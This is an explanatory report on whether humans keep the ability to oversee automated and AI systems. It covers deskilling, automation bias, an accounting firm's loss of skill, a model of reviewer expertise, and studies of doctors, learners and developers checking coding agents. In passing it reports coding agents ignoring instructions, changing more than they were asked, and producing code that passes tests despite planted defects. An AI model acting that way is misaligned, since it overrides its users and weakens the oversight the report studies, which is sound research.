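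After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Plants therefore need alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is too large to control.

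A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to judge whether the system is doing the job well. If the system weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator can't follow the calculation and can only decide whether the result looks acceptable. A farmer looking at a finished yield map has to do much the same.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice dealing with faults. At one plant she knew of, operators switched the process to manual control at night unless managers were present, apparently to get practice.

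### Four reasons for missing an error

When an overseer lets an error through, an observer may not be able to tell why. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, distinguish three possible reasons. The overseer may have lost track of what is happening, may be deferring to the automated aid, or may have become less competent. The cotton growers of Warangal suggest a fourth reason, which is that the person never had a chance to become competent.

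Even a fully skilled expert may not know what is happening today. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly has not had that time. Gaube and colleagues draw a related distinction for AI between taking over from a failing system, which requires awareness of the situation, and catching its errors, which depends on being able to recognise them.

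Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated aid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says researchers have found that people in aviation and other monitoring work accept wrong advice and miss problems the aid did not flag. It says there is also evidence of the bias in medical diagnosis with AI. Its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Experts show the bias too, and a 2010 review that Gan and Gan cite found that training and instructions had not prevented it.

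Deskilling, as used here, includes both losing a skill and never learning it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses the word only for losing a skill. It describes this as the easiest problem to see, because earlier assessments show what the person used to be able to do, but that is true only where somebody carried out those assessments. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who use AI agents for a task may never develop the basic skills to become experts in it. A test for decline would miss these people, as it would miss the cotton growers.

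To tell the four apart, researchers would have to give overseers cases with known errors and vary the conditions.

| Why the overseer missed the error | What testing would show |
|---|---|
| They had not followed the current situation | They find the error once they have had time to catch up |
| They deferred to the aid | They find such errors when working alone, but miss them when the aid does |
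| They had lost the skill | They miss such errors when working alone with plenty of time, though they used to find them |
| They had never acquired the skill | They miss such errors when working alone with plenty of time, and always have |

Several of these can be true of the same person, and one can lead to another. *AI as Teammate* argues that each decision to accept the aid's answer may be reasonable, but that together these decisions weaken the skill. People used to an aid may also try less hard in a test without it, which would lower their scores even if their skill had not declined.

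Most evidence covers only one of these conditions. In the programming experiment described earlier, participants missed 43 of 71 planted defects while they could use the AI agent. Some may have trusted the agent too much, and others may not have known enough Python. The same participants did not also check code without the agent, so it is unclear how many of the missed defects were due to each cause.

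### The accounting firm that lost a skill unnoticed

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a firm where people discovered they had lost skills only after the software was gone. The firm, which the paper calls AccComp, is an accounting company in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. When the researchers went there in November 2016 to ask about automation in general, three experienced accountants surprised them by saying they were struggling with a task that software used to do for them.

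The task was managing fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and cars, which lose value over time. Companies report this depreciation in their accounts and to the tax authority under different rules, so an accountant has to track the difference between the two figures from year to year. If nobody adjusts for it, the difference can grow large and be hard to trace to its source. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn mostly by doing the work.

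Until 2008, AccComp's accountants did much of this by hand. The firm then bought a specialised program, which the researchers call FAMSyst. An accountant entered each asset's cost and how it should depreciate. The program calculated the figures for the accounts and for tax, allocated the difference between them, and produced a report laid out like the tax form. It also included answers to questions the tax office might ask, and the supplier updated the program whenever the law changed. According to the technology site Stuff, the program followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning.

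The accountants did not notice they were losing the skill because, with the program, the once-frequent errors in their reports almost disappeared, along with most of the letters from the tax office. "It worked!" one accountant told the researchers, explaining why she had seen no danger. The accountants gradually stopped following the steps of the calculation, keeping up with tax law and checking the reports, although they were still legally responsible for them. One copied the program's suggested answers straight into her replies to the tax office. Another stopped paying attention in training sessions, reasoning that any new rule would be in the program. They rarely pressed the help key that showed how the program had processed an item.

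As a precaution, AccComp made one accountant the "key user", who went to outside training and passed on what they learned. The firm encouraged the others to go but did not require it, and nobody tested what they knew.

In 2015, senior managers replaced the firm's accounting software with a single system that had no functions for managing fixed assets. They had not realised how much FAMSyst did. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier report on the same firm, adds that the accountants could not say which features they needed because they did not know everything FAMSyst did. One accountant said the planners of the new system had left out the allocation of depreciation differences as a "luxury feature". The key user was unhappy with the change and soon left, so the firm lost much of its remaining expertise.

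The accountants went back to spreadsheets. Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking why balance sheets did not match. According to the 2018 report, nobody had allocated the depreciation differences for two years. The omission was hard to notice because the accounts looked complete to the people preparing them. AccComp had to hire consultants from FAMSyst's supplier to trace the errors and correct the tax reports. One accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions, and the client had asked how it could trust AccComp's figures now.

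The accountants then relearned the task. They opened old client records in an offline copy of FAMSyst and worked backwards from its results. They also studied the law and wrote their own manuals. AccComp made training compulsory this time, and by mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reported that the firm's accounting manager still considered FAMSyst highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught the team off guard.

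### The loops behind the loss

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain these events with a pattern that the management writer Peter Senge called "shifting the burden". For example, someone who is always tired can drink coffee or sleep better. Coffee works at once, so the person puts off fixing their sleep and comes to need more coffee. At AccComp, the burden was a tedious and difficult task, and the researchers describe four feedback loops involving it. A balancing loop reduces the burden, and a reinforcing loop strengthens itself.

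- **Mindfulness (balancing).** People do a burdensome task attentively, this builds their skill, and the task slowly becomes easier.
- **Reliance (balancing).** People hand the burdensome task to software and get relief immediately.
- **Individual skill erosion (reinforcing).** Relying on the software makes people complacent, so they pay less attention and lose skill. The task would now be harder for them to do themselves, which gives them more reason to rely on the software.
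- **Organisational skill erosion (reinforcing).** The software improves the firm's results, so managers see no problem and do little to enforce training. Workers then pay still less attention.

The accountants could use the program's explanations to follow the calculation, but the explanations also reassured them that they could look things up if needed. Explanations that nobody reads may increase reliance without adding to anyone's knowledge.

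The loops are a plausible account of what people remembered, but only four interviewees had experienced the loss first-hand, and the interviews began after the program was gone. Nobody tested the accountants before, during or after they used it. Some of their difficulties could also have come from the extra work and a new system badly suited to the task. But these would explain the missing allocations less well, because one accountant said they had not known the job needed doing.

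The accountant may never have known how to manage fixed assets without the program. The 2018 report says that one accountant had lost the skill, while another had never acquired it because they had not managed fixed assets before the program arrived. In 2016 both needed help with this work. The accountants made mistakes when they no longer had the program to follow, so the case is not evidence of harm from automation bias. The program's answers had been correct, and accepting them had caused no errors.

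The 2018 report compares the accountants with Stone's farmers, whose skills it says degraded gradually and unnoticed, but the two groups were in nearly opposite circumstances. The farmers in Warangal could not learn about their seed because the brands were confusing and soon disappeared. The accountants had a consistent program with a clear manual and could have learned a great deal from it, but they had no pressing reason to.

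### Why a careful organisation might do the same

A model by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, casts doubt on the idea that the firm lost its skills through complacency and that a more careful one would have kept them. In the model, an organisation that knows its people will lose skill without practice, and pays the full cost of every error they miss, can still be right, on its own terms, to let the skill go.

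The organisation's reviewers look for one kind of error and are allowed to wrongly flag 5% of sound cases. They draw on ordinary checks that need no special expertise, their own expertise and, when it is working, an automated checker. Gan and Gan use d′, the z value of the hit rate minus that of the false-alarm rate, to measure how well this combined evidence separates faulty cases from sound ones.

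Suppose the reviewers find 50% of errors on their own and 91.1% with the checker. The z value is −1.645 for a false-alarm rate of 5%, 0 for a hit rate of 50% and about 1.348 for a hit rate of 91.1%.

- **Without the checker:** d′ = 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645
- **With the checker:** d′ = 1.348 − (−1.645) = 2.993

In the model, the squared d′ values of independent sources of evidence add together. The squared d′ is 2.71 for the reviewers alone and 8.96 with the checker, so the checker contributes 6.25. Of the reviewers' 2.71, ordinary checks account for 0.25 and the reviewers' expertise for 2.46.

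The same formula shows how much that expertise adds alongside different checkers. Gan and Gan compare three checkers, which contribute 2.25, 6.25 and 16 to the square of d′.

| Automated checker | Errors found without expertise | Errors found with expertise of 2.46 | Gain from expertise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 50.0% | 37.4 |
| Least informative | 47.5% | 72.0% | 24.5 |
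| Intermediate | 81.7% | 91.1% | 9.4 |
| Most informative | 99.1% | 99.6% | 0.5 |

The reviewers are equally skilled in every row, but with the best checker they have almost nothing left to find. Keeping them in practice costs money because people work more slowly than the machine. An organisation with an excellent checker pays for that practice mainly to prepare for the checker's failures, so the rarer those failures are, the less practice it will pay for.

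Gan and Gan simulated an organisation that makes this choice every period. The table shows how much routine work the organisation keeps for practice after the checker has been working for a long time, and what share of errors its reviewers then find.

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Found while the checker works | Found when it first fails | Found 5 periods later | Found 10 periods later |
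|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

Using the best checker instead of the worst raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker works, but lowers it from 75.0% to 21.5% when the checker first fails. By then the reviewers are not much better than people with no expertise, who would find 12.6%. The organisation starts rebuilding expertise at once, and most of the gap closes within ten periods.

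A better checker is still worth having. When the organisations start with equal skill, the expected cost of errors and upkeep per period is 1.835 with the worst checker, 1.203 with the intermediate one and 0.701 with the best. Over the long run, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the worst. It does worse only during failures, when it misses 41.3% of errors, compared with 23.0% for the organisation with the worst checker.

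Some organisations can't accept such a bad spell, however good the average. Suppose a rule required reviewers to be able to find at least half of all errors whenever the checker failed. With either of the two weaker checkers, the organisation would already meet it. With the best one, it would have to spend another 0.106 per period, about 15% more, bringing the total to 0.807. That is still well below the cost with either of the other checkers. So on these numbers, an organisation worried about failures should buy the best checker and pay for the extra practice or training.

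An organisation has less reason to maintain its reviewers' skill if others bear most of the damage. In the model, an organisation that uses the intermediate checker and pays for only 30% of the harm maintains so little skill that its reviewers find 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%.

### How large a reserve to keep

Retraining people after the checker fails can't improve the decisions they make before the training takes effect. Gan and Gan calculate how much skill reviewers would already need. Suppose each decision requires a capability of 1, reviewers lose 10% of their capability each period, and new training has no effect until four periods after the failure. If they start with exactly 1, they meet the requirement for the first decision but fall to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 for the next three. To have 1 left for the fourth decision, they must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or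 about 1.372.

They would therefore need about 37% more capability than the job requires. This reserve can be smaller if new staff are about to finish training, or if checking by hand during the failure keeps people in practice. They may need no reserve if the organisation can safely stop work or has a second checker that fails independently.

Accepting more false alarms also helps. If the organisation with the best checker let its reviewers wrongly flag 20% of sound cases during a failure, instead of 5%, they would find 50.6% of errors at the start instead of 21.5%. But the reviewers would be no better at telling good work from bad, and somebody would have to deal with four times as many false alarms.

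The length of failures matters as well as their frequency. Two checkers might each be unavailable 20% of the time, one for many short spells and the other for a few long ones. When the spells are long, a checker that works today will probably work tomorrow, so skill seems less worth the effort while the checker is working. In the simulation with the intermediate checker, the benefit of a first unit of skill is 1.98 while the checker works and 4.38 once it has failed.

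### When the result changes

The simulation uses illustrative numbers rather than data from a real workplace. Gan and Gan assume that people lose 15% of their skill per period without practice or training, but do not say how long a period is. A different rate of loss would change the results, so the 21.5% figure is not a forecast for any particular job.

The model also assumes that people know when the checker has failed and immediately start rebuilding their skills. At AccComp everyone knew that the program was gone, but for months nobody realised that a step was missing. The model's organisation is well informed, whereas AccComp's managers withdrew the program without knowing what it did. A firm that had deliberately let its skills decline would presumably have trained people first or kept the program.

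In the model, a better checker makes human skill less valuable because people and the checker supply evidence about the same errors. If people's expertise mattered only when the checker failed, improving the checker would not by itself make that expertise less valuable. Some tools make expertise more valuable. For example, a yield map can give a farmer who knows the field a new reason to dig in one corner of it, while a stranger could do little with the same map.

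A reversal is also mathematically possible if the checker is weak and the organisation tolerates a false-alarm rate of less than about 2.3%. Reviewers then need strong evidence before they flag anything, so they miss most errors. A little more evidence from the checker can bring many cases close to the point where an expert's own evidence would settle them. With a 1% limit on false alarms, the reversal occurs when reviewers find between 3.9% and 28.5% of errors. It can't occur if the checker and ordinary checks together find at least half of the errors.

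Even where a better checker reduces practice, people may keep the skill because someone still teaches it. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' calculation and problem-solving skills. Schoolchildren have teachers who make them practise, whereas AccComp left most of its accountants to decide for themselves whether to practise. Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI may do more harm than calculators because it takes over composing ideas as well as doing arithmetic, but they regard this as a hypothesis with limited support.

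### Testing whether people can still check

An organisation can test whether its own staff are losing the ability to check automated work. Gan and Gan propose choosing a specific kind of error and testing people on new cases where the right answer is known. If real errors are too rare, testers can plant some in work they have already verified. Bainbridge warned against making a working system fail more often to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. Planting errors in a separate test avoids that problem, but the test covers only the kinds of error that testers thought to plant.

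The same people take the test with and without the checker. Testers also score the checker alone, and they count false alarms as well as hits. In the worked example, the reviewers score 2.71 and the checker 6.25, so together they should score 8.96. If people using the checker scored only 7, they would find about 84% of errors instead of 91%. They might be deferring to the checker and ignoring what they knew, they and the checker might tend to miss the same errors, or the checker's pass-or-fail flags might leave out useful detail. A score above 8.96 would suggest that people and checker were more useful together than the model predicts.

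Retesting the checker on current work can reveal that it has become less accurate without anyone noticing. Retesting the people shows how fast they lose skill, provided the organisation also records how much they practise. Rules for airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators already require recent practice, but Gan and Gan would base the minimum amount of practice on how many errors people must be able to find.

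These tests have to be large. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the squared score has a standard error of about 0.8. In the example, the reviewers would lose only 0.37 in one period without practice or training, so a single retest could easily miss the decline. The testers would need many more cases, a longer interval between tests or results pooled from many people.

Gan and Gan suggest testing whether the checker caused a decline by giving it to different teams at different times, in random order, and comparing the teams' unaided scores. A simple before-and-after comparison can't rule out changes in effort or in the cases, which is one objection to a much-discussed study of doctors' unaided detection in colonoscopy. The random order would help with both problems. But it would not show whether people could take over a live process at short notice, because the model leaves out awareness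 of the current situation. To test that, an organisation would have to switch the checker off during an exercise and measure how long its staff took to understand what was happening.

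## What studies of people working with AI have measured

In late 2021, four colonoscopy clinics in Poland installed AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. As part of a trial, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so researchers could see how the doctors did without it.

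### Colonoscopies without AI in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the AI software arrived with those performed without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it, but the true fall could be small.

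The 19 doctors were experts who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. They had used the AI much less; the study's data include 734 examinations with it, or about 39 per doctor. It would be surprising if they lost a skill built up over decades after so little use of an aid. They may instead have searched less carefully because they had become used to waiting for a marker. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI.

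AI may not have caused the fall in the detection rate. Nobody knows how many of the patients had adenomas, so the rate doesn't show what share of those patients the doctors identified, and it can change because the patients changed. The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and more of them were men. The doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period. But they used only two age groups, under 60 and 60 or over, so they didn't account for age differences within each group. They also didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination.

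The clinics' work changed in the same months, because Poland suspended its national bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the clinics used the free capacity to see people on their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may not have been much busier overall, because they had stopped doing the screening examinations, but the study has no record of how long they spent inspecting the bowel, so it cannot show whether they hurried. People from a waiting list may also differ from earlier patients.

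Two other details make the result less alarming. The rate fell most at the two clinics where it had been highest, which would happen if their rates had been high by chance in the months before they began using AI. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination stayed at about 0.06.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. In a letter to the journal with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors might be reallocating their skill. A doctor who lets software spot growths could focus more on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do about the growths. This is possible, but Budzyń and colleagues did not measure what the doctors focused on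 instead.

Another letter pointed out that the detection rate left out sessile serrated lesions, which are also linked to later cancers. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors agreed that the loss might be greater for these growths because finding them takes more mental effort. They called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to test whether the effect was real.

### Colonoscopy studies that found no decline

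Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp, or growth, of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

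| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped only the less experienced doctors. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last after they removed the AI. The final figure of 36.3% was higher than in the first phase, but the patients in the final phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers found that the doctors were doing about as well as at the start. Between the first and last phases, six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

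The results for the experienced doctors don't rule out a loss. The confidence interval is consistent with their detection rate falling from 28.3% to about 23% or rising to about 31%. The less experienced doctors' rate stayed level, but they had an average of 17 more months of practice by the last phase, so a loss could have offset any improvement from that practice. No group worked without AI throughout. Doctors also estimated the polyps' sizes themselves, so a change in how they judged 5 millimetres would alter the result.

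Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their findings differ from the Polish ones because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Both studies could be right if people search less carefully while they are used to an aid and recover once it is gone. A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues counts against this explanation. It followed 53 doctors for three years as they did some examinations with AI and some without. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients continued to improve in the examinations without AI, while those below that rate showed no significant change.

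However, the doctors could have improved with practice over the three years, and this could have hidden a loss of skill from using AI. The patients may have differed too. Doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of the patients they examined without AI and 0.7% of those they examined with it. Responding to critics in *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues attributed this gap to small numbers and probably to unmeasured differences between patients. They said their results showed no evidence of deskilling but called for caution.

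Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally. This goes against the concern that people who train with AI could fail to acquire a skill that older doctors already have. But the study covered only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

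A 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, identified only the Polish study as having direct evidence about skill after exposure to AI. The Norwegian and Japanese studies also measured skill after exposure and found no decline. None of the three studies randomly assigned doctors to AI exposure, so the medical evidence doesn't settle whether AI makes experienced people worse at working without it.

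### Learning a programming library

Experiments on learning have stronger designs. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They randomly chose half to receive an AI chat assistant that could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio and then took a quiz without AI.

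The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which is 15% of the available points, although the paper gives the difference as 17%. They were not significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which means finding and diagnosing errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI dealt with more errors. They ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for the programmers with AI. Fixing some of these errors required understanding how Trio works. The breakdown by question type was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score.

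Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
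| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 86% comes from only two people. The 24 people in the table averaged about 51%, and the programmers without AI scored about 15 percentage points higher, which implies an average of roughly 66%. The people who asked only about concepts therefore learned about as much as those without AI.

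Participants were not randomly assigned to these groups, so those who asked how a library works may have been keener or more able than those who asked for the answer, and might have done better on the quiz anyway. One comparison does suggest that thinking matters more than time. People who typed out the AI's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it, but did not score notably better.

Shen and Tamkin also had trouble getting people to work without AI. In their first pilot, 35% of the participants in the group without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check for AI use. If participants secretly use AI, a remote test could overstate their unaided skill.

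The study covers about an hour, and the participants didn't need Trio for their jobs. A programmer who had to use it every day might soon catch up. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents, which do more of the work on their own, than with the chat assistant, but they didn't test an agent.

### Doing worse and giving up once the AI is gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. Participants worked through fraction problems or reading comprehension questions, with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems. Participants could skip any problem.

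| Experiment | Participants in the analysis | Solved: had AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first version probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers, so that group may have kept more weak participants. In the second version, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before the AI appeared. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

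Participants earned the same however many problems they solved, so a lower score might reflect less effort as much as less ability. In the first experiment, the people who had used AI solved 17 percentage points fewer of the problems and skipped 9 points more. Even if they would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain only about half of the gap, and the same is true of the other two experiments. The rest came from wrong answers, perhaps because people had practised less or were trying less hard.

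As with Trio, the way people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second fractions experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. All these groups had done about equally well on the first test, but the AI users chose how to use it, so the hints may not have caused the difference.

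These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards, so they don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours. A longer experiment in schools found something similar. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial in which Bastani and colleagues randomly gave some of about 1,000 high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Those students did 48% better than the others while practising but 17% worse in a later exam without GPT-4. Liu and colleagues note that a version of the AI set up as a tutor reduced this harm.

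In all of these experiments, people with AI missed practice that the others got. The experiments are good evidence that handing over a task slows learning, but weaker evidence about what happens to skilled people who stop practising, like the accountants who relied on software for years.

### How developers check coding agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they check coding agents in their own work. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and mostly reviewed the result afterwards. Several found this review hard because they had not written the code, and one had trouble even changing a font size.

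The developers had found four ways to avoid checking everything.

Some developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done. They worked hard to agree on a plan, then checked it more closely than the code. This saves time if the agent follows the plan, but the developers also described agents that ignored instructions or forgot earlier decisions.

Some participants took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One said that reviewing test results was easier than going through the code. This check is only as reliable as the tests, and the code passed all the available ones despite the defects that Dissanayake and colleagues had planted in it.

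Others skimmed function names, the agent's reasoning or its summary of the changes. One of them asked the agent to draw a diagram of how data moved through the code. A summary or diagram can reveal a missing part, but it comes from the same agent that made the mistake.

Developers also trusted the agent when working with something unfamiliar. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works," the developer said. Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but agreement is reassuring only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

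An expert can use the first three shortcuts sensibly, because knowing the code helps them decide which parts need a closer look. Dhanorkar and Passi disagreed at first about whether the shortcuts were risky or simply a way of coping. The fourth is harder to defend, because it means doing the least checking on work where one is least able to spot a mistake. A person who had never learned the skill would have to do the same.

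Some developers were more careful. One read and approved every line of code that other systems depended on, and another sometimes checked an agent's code more strictly than a colleague's. The interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. They also don't show that reviews became less thorough, because the researchers did not ask the developers to compare them with their past reviews of code written by people.

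In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers said they watched an agent's output and stepped in when needed. Their most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they asked (51%). Developers can notice these problems by comparing the work with what they wanted, but it is harder to notice when code does what they asked and quietly breaks something else.

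*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers also had agents supervise other agents, and that review was the part of supervision they delegated most extensively. Some reviewed the work themselves after several rounds of review by agents, reasoning that people and agents catch different errors. Others did some of the supervision themselves to maintain their own understanding of the work.

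Many developers feel that they are gaining skills. In a survey of 331 Microsoft developers, reported in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026), 36.9% described doing work that had been beyond their reach, and some said they had learned new skills with AI. The survey question was what AI let them do that they could not do before, so the answers were likely to describe gains. The developer who released a feature in Go would fit among the 36.9%, having gained the ability to produce Go code but not to judge it.

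### Unaided work, learning and catching the AI's errors

A person who relies on AI might do worse without it, learn more slowly, or miss more of the AI's errors. Oversight depends on catching those errors, and performance without AI and speed of learning are imperfect predictors of that ability. A doctor who finds fewer growths when working alone might still catch the ones the software misses, if people find those easy to spot. Another doctor might do as well as ever alone but stop looking for growths whenever the software is on.

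In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%) with the AI on. If they had searched as well as before and the software had only added to what they found, the rate should have been at least as high as the earlier 28.4%. The shortfall could mean that doctors had begun to miss growths that the software missed too, but it was not statistically significant after adjustment, and the changes in patients could also explain it. Budzyń and colleagues did not report which growths the software had failed to mark, but they cite an experiment on breast cancer screening in which doctors became significantly worse at detection when they expected AI support.

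Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions come closer to the skill an overseer needs, and random assignment makes it likely that using AI caused the lower scores. But the quiz covered a library that participants had first seen an hour earlier. A programmer reviewing an agent's work has to look for errors without knowing whether there are any.

The programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues measured how often people caught an AI's errors, and experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Experienced users might have done worse if months of delegation had badly damaged their ability to check its work. But the experiment was small and could have missed a moderate effect, and experienced users may have been better programmers to begin with.

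*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* makes the much stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Under the heading of diminishing oversight ability, it cites the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues and studies in which people mistook fluent writing or the presence of citations for accuracy. These findings are evidence that people often check AI badly, but they could have done so from the first day they used it. None of the studies described here tested the same people's ability to catch an AI's errors before and after a long period of delegating work to it.

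## How far the farm evidence applies to people who oversee AI

Until someone tests the same people before and after a long period of delegating work to AI, the claim that AI will make its overseers less capable has to rest partly on evidence from other kinds of work. Farming is a good guide only if people who oversee AI depend on practical knowledge as farmers do.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from 2026, puts the worry in general terms. People stay competent through practice, and AI now does the work they used to practise on, so a more capable system can leave weaker oversight behind it. To show that this harms results, the argument needs four premises:

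1. Noticing subtle failures takes knowledge that people gain by doing the work.
2. Delegating the work to AI takes away the doing.
3. Nothing else supplies the knowledge.
4. Human checks still make a difference to the outcome.

### Testing the premises

Doing the work teaches people to notice some failures. Someone has to know that the ground is poor to doubt a heavy potato yield from it. But in the German lameness survey, farmers who saw their cows every day thought far fewer were lame than visiting vets did, and the vets relied on training and a scoring system rather than years with the herd. Practice seems to teach people what is normal for a particular case, which helps them notice sudden changes, but someone with an explicit standard may be better at noticing a fault that everyone has got used to.

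Overseers who know the work can still miss errors. The World Economic Forum article cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots had error rates of around 55% even though they had the information they needed to catch the problem. A lack of basic skill is an unlikely explanation. According to Gaube and colleagues, catching an AI's errors depends on how detectable they are, how capable the overseer is, and whether the available interventions work. Lost practice affects only the overseer's capability.

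How much of the work people stop doing themselves depends on how they check the AI's output. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes a study in which experts in psychology and computer science oversaw an AI that graded student tests, a task they used to do themselves. They had a sample solution and 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, less than 15 seconds per answer. They often checked every test anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases, or on places where the AI was likely to award points unfairly.

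An overseer who regrades everything stays in practice, but then the AI saves little time. Concentrating on borderline cases saves time but gives the overseer less practice with ordinary-looking answers, where a subtle failure would be.

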